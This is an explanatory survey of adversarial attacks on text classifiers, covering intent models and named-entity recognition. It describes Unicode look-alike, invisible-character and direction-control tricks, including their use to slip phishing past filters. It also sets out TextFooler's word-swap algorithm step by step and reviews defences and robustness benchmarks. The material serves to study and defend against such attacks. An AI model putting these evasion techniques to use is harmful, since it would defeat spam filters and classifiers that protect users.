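TextAttack's guide says that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same. This is true of the stored characters but not of what appears on a screen. Computers store text as numbered characters under the Unicode standard, and the Latin "a" (number U+0061) looks the same as the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) in most fonts. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes four ways to exploit this:

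- Look-alike characters replace ordinary letters.
- Invisible characters, such as U+200C, sit between letters without showing.
- The backspace character, U+0008, removes a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text.
- A direction control, U+202E, makes the display run from right to left, so the characters appear in a different order from the one the model receives.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) tested invisible characters on commercial text services. It identified 24 usable characters, most of which would not normally appear inside an English word. Inserting one disrupts the step that matches words to the model's vocabulary. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), the attack affected tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and made Google Translate mistranslate text. Criminals had used the trick before researchers tried it on language models. *Fall of Giants* reports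 that in 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing messages that got past Microsoft's filters with zero-width characters inside their links.

The attacker can also search for the most damaging places to put such characters. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used a method by Boucher and colleagues against a model that checks claims against written evidence. The method combines and varies a pool of altered sentences and keeps those that most reduce the correct answer's score, up to a fixed number of changes. It needs no access to the model's parameters. The search often selected names and main verbs, which the claim depended on.

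An attack like this fails if a phone network strips out the look-alike or invisible characters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, tested this by sending altered messages from end to end over SMS and its successor RCS. Both kinds of character arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android and iPhone. A human reader still gets exactly the same meaning, which no attack that swaps words can guarantee. The attack needs stored text as input, so it has no direct equivalent for a spoken request.

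### Replacing words until the answer flips

Most research on text attacks has concentrated on swapping words. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, has become a common point of comparison. It is a black-box attack that needs only the model's label and confidence scores, and it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label drops. The importance of word w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the score of label Y. If the deletion flips the answer, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by importance and leave out function words such as "the".
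2. For the most important word, list up to 50 substitutes. These are the nearest words in a set of vectors built to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. Remove substitutes that are a different part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun.
4. Put each remaining substitute into the sentence and remove those that change the meaning too much. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into one vector, supplies the measure. The attack compares the vectors before and after the change by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way.
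5. If any substitute flips the answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

In one film review, the characters were "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which flipped the classifier's answer. On a set of film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%, so the ranking in the first step accounts for much of the attack's effect.

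These examples were less effective against other models. Two older neural networks still got about 85% right on long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. When Jin and colleagues tested two other networks on much shorter texts altered in the same way, the networks scored only 55% and 58%. Wang and colleagues report far stronger transfer for their own method, with success rates above 90% in black-box tests. How well text attacks transfer between models therefore seems to depend on the attack and the task.

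### Counting the possible sentences

A short request shows why the attack goes word by word. Take 8 words with 10 substitutes each and let the attacker change at most two. There are 8 × 10 = 80 sentences with one change. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight words and 10 × 10 pairs of substitutes for each, which gives 2,800 more:

80 + 2,800 = 2,880 sentences

If an attacker can only replace a limited number of words from a fixed list of substitutes, a tester can run a model on every altered sentence and find its exact worst case within that limit. No comparable test is possible for an image. However, the number of altered sentences rises steeply with sentence length and the number of changes allowed. An eight-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has 11⁸ − 1 altered versions, or about 214 million, if the attacker can change any number of words. A 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes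 per word has 476,000 if the attacker can change at most two.

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices. For the 8-word request it needs at most 89 queries: one for the original, 8 for the deletions and 80 for the substitutes. Jin and colleagues report similar averages of 60 queries for texts of about 8 words and 166 for reviews of about 20.

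Greedy search can miss a pair of changes that only works in combination. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared it with a genetic algorithm, which recombines many altered sentences. Under the same filters, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,226 queries per review instead of 77. TextFooler's search had previously looked better than the genetic one because of its higher published success rate, which Morris and colleagues traced to more lenient filters.

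### When the correct answer changes too

Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task as much as on the words. "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" are separate intents in the data of Einolghozati and colleagues, and a model that treated them alike would delete an alarm the user wanted to keep. If a developer defined a single intent for silencing an alarm, swapping one word for the other would be harmless.

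One negating word can reverse a request, as when "Wake me at seven" becomes "Don't wake me at seven". In entity recognition, swapping one name for another can change the entity type. "Ekeus heads for Microsoft" is as fluent as "Ekeus heads for Baghdad", but the last word is now an organisation instead of a location.

Jin and colleagues give a subtler example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Replacing "kid" with "girl" therefore changes the correct answer, though the same substitution might be acceptable in a film review.

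The label can also change while the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would make the original label wrong. Conversely, "Play a song by Joan Baez" and "Play a song by Bob Dylan" differ in meaning but have the same intent. Preserving meaning is thus a convenient stand-in for preserving the label, but testing for one does not show whether the other holds.

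### How people judge the altered sentences

The results depend heavily on what the judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). TextFooler's sentences averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment. The judges also labelled the sentences, and gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for entailment.

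Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They considered 4 the minimum, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Half of TextFooler's outputs also had more grammatical errors than the original sentences, according to a grammar checker.

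Hauser and colleagues went further and highlighted each changed word in a short stretch of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements averaged above "somewhat agree" on the question of whether the meaning survived. Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted a sentence as valid only if every change in it was valid. If q is the share of valid changes and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is about

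Σ p(i) × qⁱ

If each change has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), a sentence with two changes has about a 6% chance, and one with four has about a 0.3% chance. On this basis, an estimated 96% to 99% of the successful attacks by four methods did not preserve meaning.

The formula treats the changes in a sentence as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid examples too high, because several acceptable changes together can still distort a sentence. The estimate could also be too low, because bad replacements may cluster in certain sentences and leave others intact. Chen and colleagues had annotators judge whole examples from three attacks and found 20.0% to 31.5% valid. The two studies used different attacks and instructions, so the true share is uncertain, but most examples were invalid in both.

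The candidate lists explain many of the failures. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists them separately for each sense of a word. The attack ignores these senses, so in "I highly recommend it" it can replace "recommend" with "urge", which fits only the sense of pressing for something. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. These shares are approximate because the software that assigned the senses makes mistakes.

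Attacks that use BERT itself to generate substitutes are worse at preserving meaning. BERT proposes words that fit the gap, and "hate" fits "I ___ the way" as well as "love" does. Chen and colleagues show an attack that made this swap in a positive review, with the changed answer counted as a success. Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense among 30 candidates from BERT.

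Some examples that fail to preserve meaning are still useful for testing a classifier. If an altered review is clumsy but still clearly negative, calling it positive is a real error, and the 92% agreement on labels suggests that many of TextFooler's reviews are of this kind. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had people judge the sentiment of altered reviews directly, and found that all the attacks it tested tended to succeed by changing the sentiment itself.

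### Stricter filters and lower success rates

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the changed sentences kept their meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table gives the share of attacks on BERT that succeeded before and after these changes, with the average human rating of how well the meaning was preserved where they collected one.

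| Texts | Success before | Success after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

If a model has 86% clean accuracy, an attack success rate of 10.6% would reduce its accuracy under attack to about 77%, and a rate of 86.6% would reduce it to less than 12%.

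Part of the difference arises because the original TextFooler program compares each new version of a sentence with the previous version rather than the original, so the sentence can drift a long way in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original and left the thresholds unchanged, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

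Hauser and colleagues note that the strict thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude many replacements that people accept, so the lower success rates may overstate BERT's robustness. Sentence encoders also measure similarity of meaning poorly. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing ten words with random common ones generally left the score around 0.8 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold near 0.85 or lower.

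High thresholds also favour changes to word endings, since "film" and "films" have very similar vectors. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned BERT's answer from negative to positive. Many such changes are ungrammatical, and the grammar checker misses most of them. Chiang and Lee inserted an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each test text, but the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. Some of the remaining successful attacks therefore rely on grammatical errors, though real users make those too.

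### Defences for text

Spelling correction repairs the input before the model receives it. TextAttack's guide reports the view that a spellchecker, or a model trained to undo typing errors, is quite effective against character-level attacks. Spelling correction doesn't catch swapped words that are correctly spelled, and it can introduce errors by changing an unusual name into a common word.

Character normalisation deletes invisible characters and maps look-alikes to a standard letter. Developers can use the Unicode Consortium's published lists of easily confused characters to do this. But many of these characters have proper uses. Persian spelling needs U+200C, and right-to-left scripts need direction controls, so a filter that is safe for English can damage text in other languages.

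Adversarial training carries over from images most directly when it works on word vectors. The developer shifts the vectors instead of pixels and doesn't need to find real words. But a small region around a vector may contain no other word, and a real substitution can land well outside it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with one such method, FreeLB, were still vulnerable to their attack.

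The alternative is to train on altered sentences, but the results conflict. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. Morris and colleagues tried the same approach with five random seeds and found no significant gain. Hauser and colleagues augmented the training data by replacing important words at random with words that have similar vectors. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews. Generating attacks throughout training lowered the rate on news further, to 34.5%, but took 160 hours instead of about five and a half.

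Hauser and colleagues then added a vote, somewhat like randomized smoothing for images. The system makes eight copies of the text, randomly replaces 40% of the eligible words in each and adds up the scores. TextFooler's success rate fell below 5% on both collections, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. However, they did not let the attacker query the complete system, which they acknowledge a real attacker would do. As with image defences, the 5% figure needs to be checked with an attack designed for the whole system.

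Certificates for word substitution can rule out every attack that uses a stated list of substitutes. One method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's vector takes across the allowed substitutes, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. This avoids testing millions of sentences one at a time.

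The ranges that interval arithmetic produces quickly become too wide. Suppose a word has two allowed forms with vectors (0.2, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.3), and a score equals twice the first number minus the second. The real scores are 0.5 and 0.7, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.1 to 1.1 because it also allows pairs of numbers that match neither form. Each further layer tends to add to this excess width. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods did not scale to large models and datasets.

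The value of a certificate also depends on the quality of its list of substitutes. If the list treats "pause" as a synonym of "cancel", a model certified on "Cancel the alarm" is certain to give the wrong intent for "Pause the alarm". Data augmentation with the same list would train the model to make that mistake.

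## Intent recognition under rewording, typing errors and speech errors

Much of the research on word swapping used reviews, which often give several clues to the writer's verdict, but a request to a voice assistant usually states its purpose once, in few words. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used nine collections of requests with average lengths from 6.6 to 11.9 words. In requests this short, a mistyped word may be the only one that distinguishes two intents.

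### Similar intents and no way to decline

*MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of voice assistant requests with 60 intents. In the examples shown on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, "stop" on its own is labelled as a request to mute the sound, but "stop seven am alarm" is labelled as a request to remove an alarm. "Time to sleep" is labelled as a request to turn off the lights, which a model could hardly infer from the words alone.

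When Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 language models on MASSIVE, the most common error for 21 of them was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Models of many sizes and from many developers made this mistake, so the researchers suspect overlapping labels more than weaknesses in particular models. A short list of clearly different intents is much easier to classify. The older language model BLOOM-7B got 91.4% of requests right on Snips, which has 7 intents, and 25.0% on MASSIVE.

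A trained classifier also has to choose from its list. It calculates a number zₖ, called a logit, for each label k, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so some label gets the highest probability even if the message fits none of them. If three intents have logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0, their probabilities are about 55%, 37% and 7%. If a rewording raises the second logit by 0.5, the second intent becomes more probable than the first, at 49% to 45%, and the assistant acts on the second intent instead.

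Developers can have the system decline when the top probability is low, but this only works if the probabilities match how often the system is right. Ganesh and colleagues compared the models' confidence with their actual accuracy on MASSIVE, using an approximate measure of confidence. The two differed by an average of 33.5 percentage points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model in the test, and by 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

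A classifier cannot recognize new intents without further training either. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) splits the 150 intents of CLINC150, a collection of requests to a general assistant, between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app's 75 intents, scored 96.8% on those and 0.0% on the second app's, because it had no output for the new labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM from Anthropic, was given each app's list of intents in its prompt and scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

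### Translating a request into Czech and back

Einolghozati and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how rewording affects intent models. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, on about 25,000 requests about weather and alarms. It recognised "When is dusk" as a question about sunset, but not "When is the sunset".

They generated rewordings in two ways. The first was back-translation, which meant translating each sentence into Czech or Spanish and then back into English. They kept the five highest-ranked English versions, minus any that matched the original. Translating through Czech mostly changed the verbs, so "restart alarm for school" came back as "reboot school alarm". Spanish tended to add articles and "-ing" forms, as in "pausing my current alarm".

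The other method used a noisy autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then reconstructs the sentence from them. Adding random noise to the numbers before reconstruction produces a slightly different sentence. This method reworded sentences more freely than translation did, but it also produced more nonsense.

A paraphrase can change the intent, for example by swapping "cancel" and "pause", so two people relabelled each selected sentence and a third settled disagreements. They also removed meaningless or ambiguous sentences.

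The model's exact-match accuracy was 87.1% on unaltered requests but averaged 29.2% on the altered sets, from 21.4% for the Spanish set to 34.2% for one of the two Czech sets. This is much worse than the model would do on ordinary rewording, because Einolghozati and colleagues had kept only sentences for which its predicted intent had changed. If f is the share of all rewordings that change the prediction, and the model does as well on the rest as on unaltered requests, its accuracy on all rewordings is

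f × 29.2% + (1 − f) × 87.1%

That comes to 84.2% if f is 5% and 75.5% if f is 20%. Einolghozati and colleagues did not publish f, but they expected real failures to be rare among randomly generated paraphrases, so they filtered the sentences before paying people to label them.

The filtering kept sentences that changed this model's predictions, so it could also make any other model tested on them look more accurate than it is by comparison. A second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, might get some of them right by luck. However, combining five such copies raised accuracy on the altered sets only to 31.2%, so such luck probably explains little of the result.

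### Training on pairs of paraphrases

Einolghozati and colleagues tried two defences. The simpler one, data augmentation, added back-translated versions of the training requests. Each version kept the intent label of its original request, but the existing model labelled the slots because translation often moves or changes them.

Their other defence, adversarial logit pairing, also compares the model's logits for a request with its logits for a paraphrase. Training then minimises

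ordinary loss + (λ/P) × Σ [ d(I, Ĩ) + Σₛ d(Sₛ, S̃ₛ) ]

I and Ĩ are the intent logits for the original and the paraphrase, Sₛ and S̃ₛ are the logits for slot s, d is the mean squared difference, P is the number of pairs, and λ is a weight, here 0.01. Suppose the intent logits are (2.0, 1.6, 0) for a request and (2.6, 0.8, 0.2) for its paraphrase. Both give the first intent, but d is (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.35, so training pushes the two sets of logits closer together. This is meant to keep rewording from bringing the model close to a different answer.

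The table gives exact-match accuracy. The last column covers only the altered data from the autoencoder, which neither defence used in training.

| Training | Unaltered | Altered, average | Altered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Augmentation, Czech and Spanish | 86.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Logit pairing, Spanish | 84.7% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| Both, Czech and Spanish | 83.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% |

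Combining augmentation with logit pairing gives the highest average, but augmentation accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adding logit pairing to augmentation gained 1.0 point on the altered sets and lost 2.8 points on unaltered requests. It would therefore improve overall results only if at least about three quarters of the messages in use were as hard as the altered ones, while augmentation alone would improve them if at least about 6% were that hard.

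The combination also did no better than ordinary training when tested on sentences from the autoencoder. The model had mostly learned to handle paraphrases produced by translation systems, and users' own rewordings may differ from both kinds. Augmentation alone improved results on the autoencoder's sentences by 3.2 points.

### Typing errors in 500 messages

In July 2026, Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 much newer models with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Each model received a prompt with the full list of intents and had to write out the correct one, with no training examples. For the noise test, they used the first 500 English test messages in MASSIVE, about a sixth of the 2,974 counted in *Agentic Clustering* (2026). They altered each message in four separate ways: adding random typing errors, swapping two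 neighbouring words, converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation. They concentrated on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unaltered messages right.

Typing errors did by far the most damage, with published losses of 1.3, 6.9, 11.7 and 25.9 for four models. Ganesh and colleagues describe these as percentage points, but the figures don't fit a test of 500 messages. Each message is worth 0.2 points, so a model can lose 1.2 or 1.4 points but not 1.3.

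The reported losses fit the message counts if they are percentages of each model's original accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 312 unaltered messages right, so a net loss of 4 would be 1.3%. Similarly, a net loss of 42 out of 359 would be 11.7%, and 67 out of 259 would be 25.9%. The 6.9% loss is listed under Llama-3.1-8B, but it fits the version trained to follow instructions (22 out of 321) rather than the base model, so the table uses the instruction-trained version. The table gives the accuracy with typing errors under both readings of the losses.

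| Model | Unaltered | Published loss | With errors, if loss is in points | With errors, if loss is a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% | 38.4% |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where typing errors are common. It lost the least accuracy, and under both readings of the losses it is more accurate on mistyped messages than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Qwen2-7B-Instruct started from a higher accuracy, and if the losses are shares of the starting accuracy, it gets slightly more mistyped messages right than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Differences this small could be due to chance, since with 500 messages an accuracy near 62% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

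The test also used a single random seed, so each message received only one random set of errors. A model might recognize a message's intent after an error in "please" but not after an error in "alarm", so a second seed could change the losses. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The test measured losses only under random errors, not under an attack.

The large loss for the DeepSeek model may be partly due to the test's limit of 20 output tokens, since the model was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. A smaller model of the same type scored zero on unaltered messages because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning. If typing errors make the 7B version reason for longer, some of its answers could be cut off too.

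Swapping two neighbouring words lowered scores by an average of 2.2 and at most 6.4, similar to the drops from typing errors. A request such as "set alarm an for twelve" still contains every word that identifies the intent.

Converting the messages to lower case changed the results by exactly 0.0 for all 28 models, almost certainly because the messages had no capitals to begin with. The English training messages that Hugging Face displays are all in lower case, including "play daft punk" and "tell me the time in moscow". If the test messages had contained capitals, exactly zero change in 28 different models would be very unlikely. The result therefore doesn't show how the models handle capitals.

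Removing punctuation also had little effect. Accuracy fell by at most 0.8 and rose by at most 1.9, with a very slight rise on average. This was also a weak test, because the displayed messages contain little punctuation apart from apostrophes and the full stops in initials such as "b. b. c."

Most of these models made more errors on the unaltered messages than noise added. The three models that FitzGerald and colleagues trained on MASSIVE's own examples recognised 87.9% to 89.0% of English intents, while Ganesh and colleagues' best prompted model reached 71.8% on its 500 messages. Labelled examples can teach a model conventions that a list of label names does not explain, such as the link between "time to sleep" and the lights.

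### Speech with added noise

Unlike a typist, a speech recogniser usually replaces a word with one that sounds similar, so the result may contain no misspelling for a spellchecker to find. Its errors also depend on the sound that reaches the microphone, so a tester cannot imitate them by changing letters at random.

Rodrigues and Vas therefore generated actual recordings by having a commercial speech program read 120 messages from CLINC150 aloud. They added white noise at four levels and transcribed the results with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Claude Haiku and a word-count classifier then labelled the transcripts by intent. The classifier weights each word and pair of words, giving more weight to those that are rare in the collection as a whole, and adds up the evidence for each intent.

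They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power). At 20 dB the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise, and at 0 dB they are equally powerful.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Claude Haiku, correct out of 120 | Word-count classifier, correct out of 120 | Claude Haiku's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 118 | 111 | 7 |
| 20 dB | 118 | 112 | 6 |
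| 10 dB | 117 | 109 | 8 |
| 5 dB | 115 | 106 | 9 |
| 0 dB | 111 | 96 | 15 |

At 0 dB the word error rate was 28.9%. This rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser replaced, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. CLINC150 messages average 8.3 words, so a typical transcript had two or three errors. Both models still got at least 80% right, which suggests that many of the errors were in words that did not matter for the intent.

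Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% without noise to 92.5% at 0 dB, a loss of 7 correct answers. The word-count classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, a loss of 15. Claude Haiku's lead at 0 dB looks fairly solid, but the evidence that noise widened it is a difference of only 8 messages. Proportionally, Claude Haiku's errors increased more, from 2 to 9 (more than fourfold), while the classifier's rose from 9 to 24 (less than threefold).

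Rodrigues and Vas left RoBERTa out of the noise test, although it was the strongest trained model in their other comparisons. A word-count classifier treats a misheard word as unrelated to the original, whereas RoBERTa can use the rest of the sentence. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that an LLM handles speech errors better than a fine-tuned encoder. It also used a synthetic voice and steady noise, so it did not cover accents, hesitations or background speech.

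### Recognising requests the system cannot handle

A user may also make an out-of-scope request, meaning one that no intent covers. The model should then decline or ask again. Such requests need not be altered, so they test the model on unfamiliar but valid input rather than on perturbation. Still, a model that cannot decline will act on every request it misclassifies.

CLINC150's test set has 4,500 in-scope messages and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku the option of answering "out of scope", while the trained models learned it as an extra label from examples. The table shows recall and precision for the "out of scope" answer, with precision calculated from the published recall and F1.

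| Model | Accuracy on ordinary messages | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 89.2% | 85.6% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 98% |
| Word-count classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | 89% |

The LLM declined many more of the out-of-scope messages than RoBERTa did, and Rodrigues and Vas conclude that it is far better at declining. But it also declined about 160 ordinary requests, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was almost always right when it declined, so a developer could probably raise its recall by making it decline more readily, though this would lower its precision somewhat. Rodrigues and Vas did not test this.

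Across all 5,500 messages, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 88.5% for Claude Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa. Based on the table, Claude Haiku would be more accurate overall only if more than about 20% of messages were out of scope. The better choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Asking a user to repeat a request is a small nuisance, but a banking assistant that acts on a misunderstood request may move money.

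### Mathematics questions disguised as code

Some chatbot services use an intent classifier to decide which model should answer a prompt, for instance sending mathematics to one model and programming to another. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) compared such classifiers in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*. Most of the classifiers they tested use the numbers that an LLM calculates internally as it processes the prompt.

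The trained classifiers are small networks that learn from labelled prompts to predict a label from the LLM's internal vectors. The training-free classifiers summarise the vectors for each class in advance and choose the class whose summary is closest to that of the new prompt. VecStat keeps the mean and variance of each number in the vectors, whereas NormStat keeps only the mean and variance of the vectors' lengths.

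The classifiers had to tell mathematics from code and general text. Chen, Yang and Hayou had GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, rewrite 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks. The Easy version changes the vocabulary, the Medium version also changes the structure, and the Hard version recasts the whole problem in another genre, such as a bug report. The table gives the share that each classifier still labelled as mathematics. The first four classifiers used the internal numbers of Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5 received the question in a prompt.

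| Classifier | Unaltered | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, average over all tokens | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained, last token only | 96.8% | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| NormStat | 97.9% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| VecStat | 96.6% | 70.9% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 98% | 98% | 64% |

Chen, Yang and Hayou conclude that the training-free methods are more robust. They explain that a trained classifier learns a boundary from the wording of its training prompts, so coding vocabulary in a mathematics problem makes it misclassify the problem.

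NormStat's scores call for some caution, because with the same LLM it recognised only 24.6% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, a standard collection. A classifier that rarely answers "code" will look robust when every test question is mathematics disguised as code. VecStat does not have this problem, since it recognised 99.4% of the HumanEval tasks and still did far better than the trained classifiers on the Medium version. NormStat was also much weaker with the smaller Qwen3-8B, scoring 36.1% on Easy and 27.0% on Medium.

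After training on school-level word problems, RoBERTa recognised all the new problems of that kind but only 42.3% of the 500 problems in their original, undisguised form. The results varied widely between training runs.

A disguised problem can count as a perturbed input if only some of its vocabulary is replaced and the problem stays the same, which is close to the word swaps used in other text attacks. Recasting the problem as a bug report is too large a change to count, and it may also change which model should reply. If someone asks why a program returns the wrong value, a model specialised in code could be the right choice, even if the error is in the algebra.

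Chen, Yang and Hayou intended people to still recognise the problems as mathematics, but they checked the difficulty levels with GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, and reported no human labels. This makes the classifiers' near-zero scores on the Hard version difficult to interpret. Even GPT-5 gave the intended label for only 64% of those problems, and a person might also send some of the rest to the programming model.

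## Named entity recognition under changed names, contexts and spelling

An intent model makes one decision per message, but an NER model makes one per token, so it has more chances to go wrong. If a model labels each token correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every token in a 20-token sentence right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). F1 scoring is also strict, because a name counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type are right.

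Tags also depend on their neighbours. Many systems mark the first token of every name with B and the rest with I, so the second token of a person's name cannot carry the tag for the inside of a location. To keep the tags consistent, many NER models end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores whole sequences of tags. It chooses the sequence with the highest total

Σᵢ [ E(i, tᵢ) + T(tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) ]

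where E(i, t) is the score of tag t for token i, and T(s, t) is the score for tag t coming after tag s. Changing one token can therefore alter the tags of the tokens next to it.

A model can recognise a name from the name itself or from the words around it. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, give the example of "Wilson", which can be a person or a maker of sports equipment. The word "rackets" nearby is much stronger evidence for the company than "tournament" is. Suppose "Wilson" is a person four times as often as a company in the training data, and "rackets" is ten times as likely to appear beside the company as beside the person. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the company. A tester can therefore change the name to see how well the model uses the context, or change the context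 to see how much the model relies on the name.

### Replacing names through Wikidata

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, did both to the test set of OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated English text. They replaced the names as follows:

1. Link each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. "Beijing" leads to entry Q956.
2. Look up the entry's class, which for Beijing is "big city".
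3. Collect other members of that class, such as Bari.
4. Give each candidate to the NER models under test as a sentence of its own, and keep only the names that they get wrong.
5. Replace the original with a random name from those left in its class.

The new names for people were random combinations of first, middle and last names. The full collection contained 279,290 new names, and 93% of the names in the test set were replaced. The share of words in test-set names that also appeared in training names fell from 68% to 31%.

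To change the context, Lin and colleagues hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and filled the gaps using BERT, a masked language model (one trained to predict hidden words). They drew from the words BERT ranked 100th to 200th in likelihood, which gave unusual but mostly grammatical sentences. They then selected versions that made the weakest of their models do worse.

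The table gives F1 for all six models. BLSTM-CRF is a recurrent network trained only on OntoNotes, while spaCy and Stanza are software packages trained on more NER data. The last three build on pretrained language models.

| Model | Original | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
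| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa-CRF's score fell 29.0 points with new names, 5.2 with new context and 33.9 with both. The combined drop is almost the sum of the separate drops, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the two attacks cause errors on different names.

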